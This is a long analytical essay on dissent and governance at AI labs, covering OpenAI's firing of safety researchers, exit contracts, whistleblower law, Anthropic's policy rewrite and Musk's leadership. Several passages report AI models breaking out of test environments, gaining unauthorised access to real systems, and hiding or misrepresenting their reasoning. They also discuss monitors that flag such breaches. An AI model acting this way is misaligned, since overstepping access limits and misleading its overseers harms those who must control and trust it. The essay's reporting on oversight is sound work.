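OpenAI replied the next day that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not fired them for speaking out. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

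The company also gave reporters an internal memo by a research leader whom it did not name. In it, the leader praised the three for their contributions to AI safety, endorsed the recommendations in their letter, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the researchers had broken and how it protects staff who raise concerns.

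Press reports later in October gave a more specific explanation. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal. At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, a safety organisation whose researchers had examined OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face incident alongside METR. According to Free Press Journal, the OpenAI researchers were suspected of leaking model designs. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

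On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman about the dismissals. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and requested answers by 13 November.

### Weighing the two explanations

OpenAI does worst on giving written reasons. If Korbak's account is accurate, the company made an accusation too vague for him to answer. OpenAI has described a "pattern of misconduct" without publicly identifying any act in it. It also said the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator, and so seems to concede that contact with an evaluator was part of the case. However, Forlini reports that the company did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Fortune.

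The reported Signal chats would explain why OpenAI dismissed three people with different jobs at the same time. A company can reasonably worry about disappearing messages after a leak, because it cannot check them later. But people also use them for ordinary privacy, and Ilya Sutskever used a disappearing email to send his memo about Altman to OpenAI's directors. The setting shows that the researchers did not keep a permanent record, but it does not show what they wrote. It would matter a great deal whether OpenAI had a rule against using such messages for work, and whether it enforced that rule on anyone else.

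The reasons the researchers say they were given have little in common. OpenAI may have found unrelated violations while looking for the source of the September leak. Or it may have wanted to remove three outspoken people and kept looking until it found something on each of them. Wang's case would be the most informative if her account is complete, since few companies would fire a valued employee for opening one email by mistake and reporting it at once. OpenAI's claim of repeated violations suggests it believes there was more to her case.

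The timing of the firings does little to show whether they were retaliation or the result of a real leak investigation. All three had posted on X in September about safety or slowing AI development, but the leak to The Information also appeared that month. OpenAI had not generally punished staff for views like these. Hundreds of its employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which the company endorsed, and nobody has reported mass dismissals of the signers. This makes it less likely that OpenAI fired the three simply for what they posted, but it is weaker evidence about whether leaders had come to dislike their closeness to outside evaluators.

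The researchers have the stronger public case on whether they had permission. Korbak's role required him to talk to METR, and Balesni says directors and executives knew about his work. But they acknowledge that OpenAI was developing its policies for the investigation "in real time". They may have followed the old customs while the company was introducing stricter rules. In that case, a warning would usually be fairer than a dismissal, unless someone had clearly explained the new rules first.

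No independent reviewer has reported on the dismissals. The Safety and Security Committee could commission a review, but its directors would be examining a decision by the company's executives, and if Balesni is right, some board members might be witnesses. An outside lawyer could avoid part of that problem. METR could say something about what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR.

The evidence is too thin to conclude that OpenAI retaliated. But the company has given outsiders little reason to accept its explanation, and it holds most of the records that could support that explanation. Whatever the motive was, the dismissals may also discourage other staff from speaking up. An engineer who does not know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal will probably avoid all conversations with evaluators, including useful ones. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing clear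 rules on what staff may tell outside safety groups, which the researchers asked for in their letter. It could do this without revealing anything about the three.

A company can also leave critics unpunished and still ignore them. If a New York Times report is right, two OpenAI employees felt able to speak up, but their warning changed too little. Casar and his colleagues, citing the report, wrote that the two told executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to be quick to keep releases on schedule. Constantin reports that OpenAI has since replayed the incident with its new monitors and said they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

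### Leopold Aschenbrenner's firing

Forlini quotes Wang as writing that she and her two colleagues were not the first to leave OpenAI "under suspicious circumstances". Wang did not say whom she meant, but the closest precedent is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team whom OpenAI fired in April 2024 along with another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, relaying a report by The Information, describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation and that it was unclear what the two men had allegedly leaked. Izmailov does not seem to have publicly answered the allegation.

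Aschenbrenner gave his version that June on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies, and had sent it to some directors after a serious security incident. The company gave him a formal warning over this. Later it fired him for sharing a document about future safety measures with three outside researchers. He said this was normal practice, that he had checked the document for sensitive material, and that the company objected to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #8*, cautions that these are the details "at least according to Leopold".

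OpenAI said that it appreciated the security concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, that they did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. Unlike Korbak, Aschenbrenner could name the document that got him fired. He therefore seems to have done what the company objected to, and the dispute is over whether this broke a rule that OpenAI applied to other people.

The most serious part of his account is that someone at OpenAI told him he would have received only a warning for the document if he had not also sent the security memo. If that is true, OpenAI dismissed him partly because he informed the board. The claim rests on his word, and OpenAI denies that the memo contributed to his dismissal.

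In both cases, safety researchers believed that sharing ideas with trusted outsiders was an accepted part of their work, and the company later decided they had gone too far. Together, the cases suggest a problem that OpenAI had more than two years to fix. A written rule on such sharing might not have prevented either dismissal, but it would have made each much easier to judge.

### Exit contracts and vested equity

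A month after Aschenbrenner was fired, OpenAI faced criticism over the *non-disparagement agreements* in its contracts with departing staff. These terms forbid a departing employee to criticise the company, and they are common in severance deals, where the employer pays extra money in return. OpenAI's version was unusual because staff could lose pay they had already earned.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox described the terms OpenAI set for departing employees. Much of an employee's pay came as a kind of equity that *vested*, or became the employee's own, over several years. Employees who left could lose all their vested equity unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who later counted departures from OpenAI's safety staff, refused to sign. He said he expected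 to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was embarrassed by the provision. He said he had not known about it but should have. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back equity, including papers Altman had signed in April 2023. He may have signed them without reading every clause, but he had the chance to learn of the provision more than a year before the story broke. Jason Kwon, then the chief strategy officer, said that OpenAI had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took responsibility for how long it had lasted.

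Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless those terms also bound the company. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from reporting to the government. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

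OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but the threat of doing so could still keep people quiet. Because of the secrecy clause, outsiders could not tell whether an employee had no complaints or was afraid to voice them. The lack of public criticism from former OpenAI staff before May 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they were satisfied.

Anthropic used a milder version. In July 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on LessWrong that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, that it was removing them because they conflicted with its mission, and that it would not enforce those already signed. Losing a severance payment is much less frightening than losing years of earned pay, but these terms could still have kept warnings from the public.

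No comparable exit contract from Google DeepMind or xAI seems to have become public. This is weak evidence that neither company used one, since a secrecy clause like OpenAI's would have hidden it. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind used non-compete agreements to keep some staff in Britain from joining rivals for up to a year. These agreements limit where researchers can work rather than what they can say, though they may make people more reluctant to resign over a disagreement.

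### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signers, including all four who still worked there, stayed anonymous.

The signers argued that employees are among the few people who can hold labs to account while governments do not oversee them effectively. Ordinary whistleblower law was not enough, in their view, because it protects people who report crimes, and many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. They asked the labs to make four promises:

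- not to use non-disparagement terms, or threats to vested equity, to stop criticism about risk
- to create an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

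OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was important. It pointed to an anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee. It later published its policy on raising concerns. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

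The last of the four promises is the most difficult for a lab to accept. Employees would decide for themselves when the internal channels had failed, and a mistaken or malicious employee could reveal something dangerous. Taking such information to an independent expert organisation would be safer than taking it to a newspaper, because the organisation's staff could judge a warning without publishing the secrets behind it. When OpenAI fired Korbak and Balesni, they were in contact with such organisations as part of their work, not through a reporting channel.

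An anonymous hotline offers less protection in a small team. If only four people know about a flaw in a test, their manager can probably guess which of them reported it.

### What the law protects

California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, adopts part of what the signers wanted. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it forbids contracts that would stop them from making a protected report. The EU's AI Act relies on a 2019 directive that protects whistleblowers in many industries and has covered reports of breaches of the Act since August 2026.

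| Law | What the employee must reasonably believe | Whom the employee can tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's general whistleblower law | The employer broke a law or regulation | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| SB-53 | The lab broke SB-53, or its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague on risk work with authority to investigate |
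| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | The company broke the Act or defeated its purpose | The company's reporting channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases |

SB-53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds listed in the law, such as help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. Large developers must give employees covered by the law an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell directors about reports every quarter.

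The law also covers punishment with more than one motive. An employee who sues must show that a protected report was a contributing factor, and the lab must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. The EU directive also shifts the burden to the employer, and it lets people go public if an earlier report produced no adequate response or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. It is doubtful that the directive helps a researcher employed in San Francisco much.

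Suppose a lab's handbook requires two engineers to watch every overnight test of a new model, but a manager assigns only one to save money. An engineer on the safety team complains to a director, and the lab fires her. No statute requires two people on a night shift, so California's general whistleblower law would probably not protect her.

Whether SB-53 protects her depends on details she might not know when she complains. If the two-person rule also appears in the lab's published safety framework, breaking it may violate SB-53, because large developers must comply with their own frameworks. The law also forbids materially misleading public statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk, so she might be protected if the lab had told the public that two people watch every test. But if the rule exists only in the handbook, she has to show that she reasonably believed there was a specific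 and substantial danger of catastrophe. An understaffed night shift is unlikely to be enough. Her case would be much stronger if she had logs of a model trying to escape during one of those shifts.

If she had taken the same logs to METR, SB-53 would probably not protect that disclosure, because it does not list outside evaluators among the people an employee can tell. This is odd, since evaluators may understand the logs better than a state attorney general would. The law also encourages labs to write less into their public frameworks, because staff have less protection for reporting violations of rules the frameworks leave out.

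Korbak and Balesni face the same obstacle over their contact with METR and Redwood. Their concerns might still be protected if they also raised them with managers or directors, as Balesni says he did with his work on monitorability. He would need to show that he reasonably believed he was describing a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB-53, and that raising it contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to give in court the specific reasons it has not yet disclosed.

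## Leadership and dissent at Anthropic

Whistleblower laws are of little use to employees who have no concerns or who think their leaders already share them. Many accounts describe Anthropic's staff this way. Fortune reports that seven people left OpenAI to found the company, partly because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. Nearly six years later, the seven still jointly control the special voting share created when Anthropic went public. Anthropic's leaders have had no public falling-out like the one at OpenAI in 2023.

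### Cohesion and conformity

A *shared mission* is a purpose that people across an organisation believe in and trust their colleagues to share. It can make a company keep promises that no court would enforce. An engineer who joined a lab to make AI safe will probably object if a manager skips a safety test, so a manager who depends on such engineers has a reason to run it.

A shared mission can make dissent risky, because someone who questions a decision may seem to be questioning the purpose behind it. It can also make dissent seem unnecessary, because an employee who believes the chief executive worries about the same dangers she does may assume he has already thought of her point. A rule against retaliation would not lead her to speak up, because nobody has silenced her.

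*Cohesion* means that people agree on an aim and argue freely about how to reach it. *Conformity* means that they go along with the group's conclusions because disagreeing has bad consequences for them or does not occur to them. Both lead to few public quarrels, so an outsider needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as whether leaders have reversed decisions after staff objected, what happened to the objectors' careers, and whether employees say the same things anonymously as under their own names.

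It also matters what researchers argue about. If they debate how to test the next model but never whether to train it, they may be conforming on the most important decision.

### What insiders say about the culture

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, does much of his leading in writing. Fortune (2026) reports that every two weeks he stands before the staff with a document of three or four pages and speaks for an hour about product strategy, geopolitics and the AI industry. The talk is known internally as a "Dario Vision Quest", a name he at first resisted because it sounded psychedelic. He also answers questions and posts his thoughts in a Slack channel. Palazzolo, in *The Cult of Anthropic*, says the talks are monthly.

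Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had done very well at holding together, and that its employees all believed their colleagues were there for good reasons. People who trust one another's motives can argue harder because they don't take objections as attacks, but they may also check one another's work less.

Amol Avasare, the head of growth, says employees "just argue with Dario" on Slack, according to *Anthropic's head of growth says the company culture is so open*. Palazzolo, however, reports that some researchers call the staff's devotion "cultish", and *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* describes a "bunkerlike mentality" that confuses outsiders but inspires intense loyalty. Avasare has an interest in promoting the company, and outsiders may mistake enthusiasm for obedience. Avasare's account is more specific, but it shows only that staff can disagree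 with Amodei, not how often they change his mind.

Amodei's habit of writing to the whole company protects against one of the problems at OpenAI. Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman told different people opposite things, which is much harder to do in a document everyone reads. The drawback is that employees often read Amodei's full argument before they have worked out their own.

### The February policy rewrite

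Anthropic replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a new version on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate protections in place before they reached the next level of capability. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's plans from its recommendations for the industry. The strictest protections are now among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

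Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- Tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either.
- The US government had moved toward competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had been slow.
- One company might be unable to provide the protections that the most capable models would need. A RAND report had concluded that security against the best-equipped state attackers was "currently not possible".

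Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic still has two commitments to delay. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a model that could greatly accelerate research, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has that lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race against even one careless competitor, when a pause would be hardest and perhaps most needed.

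In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, set public safety goals, and grade its own progress. It also promised to let most staff read the final risk reports without redactions. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and can report them to someone other than the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement terms to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

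The chief executive and the executive in charge of the policy still decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally see it after the decision. Their approval is required only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. This exception is sensible because Stelling and colleagues warn that companies could weaken their standards together if they measure their own risks against those of competitors.

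Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments". He still gave it credit for honesty, because he thought breaking a commitment openly was better than breaking it silently later or changing the policy just before a release.

Anthropic had loosened the policy before. According to the policy's change log, in October 2024 it doubled one of the maximum intervals between full assessments, from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it decided that these protections did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic explained each change, saying, for example, that the three-month schedule had forced teams to test frequently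 at the expense of quality. It also added thresholds during this period, including one for models that can speed up AI research.

Barkett and colleagues describe a drifting lab as one that loosens its rules in response to competitors, and the February rewrite partly fits that description. Anthropic had learned how ambiguous its tests were, and it now publishes more. But competitors' behaviour was central to its case for dropping the pause, and the replacement is looser.

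The rewrite also shows a weakness of relying on a shared mission. Anthropic's mission is for the world to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely. Employees who believe this is more likely with Anthropic at the frontier can drop a rule, such as a promise to pause, and still feel faithful to the mission. But one reason to write a rule in advance is that even people with good motives may judge badly under pressure.

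Anthropic did not say in its announcement how staff had reacted to the draft, how many had opposed the change, or whether their objections had altered the draft. According to its policy page, the company issued three more versions by the end of May.

### The dispute with the Department of Defense

In the same week, Anthropic kept a different commitment at considerable risk to its business while negotiating with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company was not opposed to military work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote on 26 February that it had been the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The department wanted permission for "any lawful use", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass domestic surveillance and fully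 autonomous weapons, and rejected the department's terms.

On 27 February Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He said every military contractor would have to cut commercial ties with the company. Amodei later replied that the law covered only the use of Claude within the department's own contracts, and that Anthropic would challenge the designation in court (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). Hours after the talks failed, OpenAI agreed to a contract that accepted the "any lawful use" wording. OpenAI said the contract made clear that existing law prohibited domestic surveillance.

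Anthropic's investors wanted a settlement. One person told Reuters that the trouble was "an ego and diplomacy problem", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The same report says Amodei could not easily give way because he would have alienated employees and customers who admired his position. The staff's beliefs made it harder for their leader to retreat, even with large investors urging him to compromise, which is how defenders of a shared mission hope it will work.

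The same beliefs did not protect the promise to pause, perhaps partly because the two military exceptions were easy to understand and any employee could have seen Anthropic abandon them. The promise to pause depended on disputed measurements and had not yet stopped any work. Keeping it could also have harmed the company more, because a company can survive without a government contract more easily than it can stop developing its main product while competitors continue. Anthropic's own explanation is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe, which would not be true of refusing to help with mass surveillance.

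### The leaked memo

Within hours of the government's announcements, Amodei sent more than 2,000 employees a 1,600-word memo, which The Information published on 4 March. He dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" and called Altman's public statements "straight up lies". He told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". He also wrote that OpenAI's employees were "sort of a gullible bunch" because of "selection effects" in who chooses to work there.

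Nolan reports that Altman responded indirectly, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. He had already admitted that his deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI had added restrictions on surveillance. Amodei had accused Altman of making it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic. But Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said OpenAI was trying to get the designation removed. Emil Michael, the undersecretary negotiating with Anthropic, had publicly called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex".

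On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of the post, which he said was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He did not withdraw any particular accusation, so readers cannot tell whether he still believed that Altman had lied. He also wrote that Anthropic had neither leaked the post nor asked anyone else to. Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) reports that the post had put the negotiations in jeopardy.

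The memo had some merit as communication with staff, because Amodei shared details that most chief executives would keep to a small group, and so let employees judge the refusal for themselves. He told them, for instance, that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk, and that this phrase covered the use he feared most.

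But he also encouraged his staff to think of OpenAI's employees as dupes. People sympathetic to Anthropic criticised this, pointing out that many OpenAI employees had signed letters supporting Anthropic's position. When a leader attributes outsiders' views to the kind of people their company attracts, his own staff can more easily ignore those views. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, which also attracts a particular kind of person.

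Nobody has established who leaked the memo or why. The leaker may have been an employee who objected to it, or one who admired it and wanted the public to read it. Knowing whether staff challenged Amodei on Slack in the five days before the leak would reveal more about the culture, but neither he nor the company has described their reaction.

### The resignations of Sharma and Coxon

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, about two weeks before the policy rewrite. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* reports that he cited safety concerns and conflicts of values, though its headline gives him a more senior title than the article does. Axios' *AI+* (2026) adds that he was leaving partly to write poetry. Anthropic does not seem to have tried to answer his reasons, which were too broad to answer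 in detail. He may have known that the company was about to drop its pause commitment, but the timing alone does not show that he left because of it.

The second person to resign, Jacob Coxon, was more pointed. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and in September he wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. In his view, Anthropic's staff had, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no competitor would be as responsible. NPR reports that the Hugging Face hack contributed to his decision to resign.

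*'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately responded to the Associated Press. Not long before, Anthropic had said it was acting to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflicted. Earlier that summer, it had disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems, and it had paused some of its evaluations.

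Three of Coxon's colleagues supported him publicly while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than people does what they intend. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior employees were the most worried. He attributed the decision to keep building to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

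More than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts, while Sharma's letter had reached about a million. Lichtenberg rightly warns that this attention is weak evidence that Coxon was right. He compares the reaction to an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it, whether or not it is true. The support from Hubinger and Marks is much better evidence, since both men knew the research and risked annoying their employer shortly before it sold shares to the public.

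It is less clear how much they risked. That month Hubinger also wrote that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, and he quoted an essay by Amodei. At Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone is consistent with the mission and with what the chief executive says. Coxon and his three colleagues largely agreed about the danger but differed over what to do about it. He called on researchers to reconsider whether to "put your head down" and keep working, while the other three stayed at Anthropic.

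The episode is good evidence that Anthropic's staff can speak frankly about risk, but weaker evidence that they can successfully oppose the company's strategy of building dangerous systems before someone worse does.

### The November report on unreleased models

On 24 November, days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Mills (2026) reported on a dispute about that strategy in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources told her that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The sources said these models were hard to contain in tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models.

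Several employees also said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and Mills found fears that leaders would choose profits over safety. Her two dozen sources included people outside Anthropic and OpenAI. She did not say which complaints came from which company, so the criticism of executives could have come mostly from OpenAI. Her reporting also does not show how many of Anthropic's thousands of employees agree.

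Anthropic did not dispute that staff were worried. A spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down even if doing so hurt the company. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

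Anthropic's point about internal models is correct and applies to its own conduct. In August it had described a "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and generating data but that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). The company said it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to sell. If employees persuaded their leaders not to release a model, the company might therefore still use it internally.

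That month Anthropic also argued that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the two companies had switched roles, since OpenAI, which had long been less cautious in public, had just slowed down.

The employees who spoke about extinction in September used their names, while those who criticised executives in November did not. If some of the anonymous critics work at Anthropic, its staff may find it easier to say that AI is dangerous than that their leaders are handling it badly. But Mills's sources were also discussing confidential models, and they may have withheld their names because even a loyal employee could lose her job for that.

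### Health, selection or silence

The best argument that Anthropic's calm is healthy is that its staff openly acknowledge problems. Hubinger said publicly that the company lacked a plan for its central problem, and Mills still described him as its alignment lead two months later. A company that demanded conformity on everything would not have tolerated this. Avasare's account of arguments on Slack also supports this view, as does the decision to show most staff unredacted risk reports, which gives potential critics information they can use.

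Selection probably explains more of the agreement. The founders left OpenAI together over a shared complaint, then hired people who found their reasoning attractive. People who think the danger is imaginary have less reason to join, as do people who think nobody should build such systems. Employees who change their minds can leave, as Coxon did. This would produce a staff who are frightened of AI and build it anyway, which is very close to how both Coxon and Marks described their colleagues.

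Anthropic has good reason to hire people who accept its reasoning, just as a hospital should prefer to hire people who care about patients. But when employees joined because they accepted that reasoning, their agreement is not independent evidence that it is right. The company needs people who can challenge its strategy without first having to resign, and hiring for agreement makes them scarce.

The possibility that people disagree but stay silent is the hardest explanation to test, especially among the leaders. The founders have strong reasons to keep any quarrel private, since they control the company jointly and two of them are brother and sister. Outsiders also know much less about them than about OpenAI's leaders, because Elon Musk's lawsuit forced OpenAI executives to produce memos and testify about one another. Ilya Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year before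 the firing, but hardly anyone outside the company knew, so a reporter judging OpenAI's leaders by their public quarrels in October 2023 would have thought they were united.

Anthropic could strengthen its case with little effort. Under the new policy, its board receives a quarterly update on staff reports of possible breaches. The company could publish the number of reports, how many it upheld and whether any delayed a model. It could also say who asked for the training delay that its spokesperson mentioned to Mills. If the request came from a researcher whom executives had at first overruled, that would be better evidence of a healthy culture than the absence of public quarrels.

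## Labs controlled by a founder or a parent company

At xAI and Google DeepMind, no board is likely to remove the leader as OpenAI's did in 2023. Disagreements at these labs have mostly led to resignations, press reports and petitions.

A lab is under *founder control* when a founder holds enough votes to stay in charge whatever anyone else wants. An employee who loses an argument with the founder has nobody higher to appeal to. She can accept the decision or leave, and after leaving she may talk to a reporter or sue.

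A lab is under *parent-company control* when another business owns it and can replace its head like any other senior manager. Employees there have more people to appeal to and thousands of colleagues who might sign a petition. But the executives who would receive it run the whole company, and a promise made to the lab years ago is only one of their concerns.

xAI formally has a parent, SpaceX, but Musk controls the parent too. Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, a Reuters report, explains that only holders of SpaceX's Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and that he controls those shares. Fortune (2026) puts his share of the votes at 79%, with 42% of the equity. SpaceX has also chosen "controlled company" status, which exempts it from the usual rule that most directors must be independent.

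### Musk's leadership at OpenAI

Most of the sworn evidence about how Musk led an AI lab comes from the trial of his failed lawsuit and concerns his years at OpenAI.

The founders fell out over control. They had decided to create a for-profit company to raise money, and Musk wanted to run it. Ruwitch (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* that Altman testified the others thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence. According to the broadcaster KION, Altman also described a "hair-raising moment" when Musk said he had not thought much about who would inherit his control but might pass it on to his children.

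SpaceX's investors face a similar uncertainty. *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) points out that if Musk died, control would presumably pass to his heirs or to the managers of his trusts, whom the prospectus does not name. He could also sell any part of his stake without weakening his control.

Greg Brockman told the jury that Musk stormed out of a meeting in 2017 when the others refused him absolute control. "I actually thought he was going to hit me," he said, according to eNCA's *Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial*. Musk had already testified that he does not lose his temper or yell. Myrow (2026), in *Musk continued his testimony from yesterday in lawsuit against OpenAI*, notes that Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk contradicts this. Musk then raised his voice at OpenAI's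 lawyer, according to an Ars Technica summary carried in TagTeam's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*.

Altman said Musk had made Brockman and Ilya Sutskever rank researchers by their accomplishments and "take a chainsaw through a bunch". Roth's *Sam Altman says Elon Musk’s mind games were damaging OpenAI* reports that Altman called the damage to the culture "huge", though he conceded that Musk was known for managing this way. Altman also said morale rose when Musk left. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that jurors heard that Musk lacked the technical competence to oversee AI development.

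Altman and Brockman were defendants, and Musk wanted the court to remove them from their jobs, so they had strong reasons to speak badly of him. Musk's side produced emails from when OpenAI's leaders admired him, including one describing him as "the most overwhelmingly competent person in the world". Those emails are not neutral either, because Musk was OpenAI's main donor at the time and its leaders had reason to flatter him.

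### The 2018 all-hands meeting

In February 2018 Musk told 50 or 60 OpenAI employees that he was leaving the board because Tesla, his car company, would be competing with OpenAI for engineers. According to Local News Matters, Joshua Achiam, a junior employee who had joined as an intern in 2017, said that Musk was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. Several safety researchers asked whether this would start a race. Achiam said that when he told Musk such a race would be unsafe, Musk became defensive and called him a "jackass".

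According to The American Bazaar, Achiam recalled that Musk was hurrying because he feared another company would get there first and misuse the technology. Anthropic's staff give similar reasoning for building systems that frighten them, but at the time two of Achiam's colleagues, Dario Amodei and David Luan, made fun of Musk's reaction. They gave Achiam a small trophy of a golden jackass, inscribed "Never stop being a jackass for safety." OpenAI's lawyers brought the trophy to court, but the judge declined to admit it as evidence.

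Musk testified that it was possible he had used the word on occasion, and that he would have said something like "Don't be a jackass", according to a news report carried by ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle. He said strong language is sometimes necessary to get people "out of their comfort zone" when a project is going wrong. Achiam rejected this explanation and said Musk was upset that someone had challenged him.

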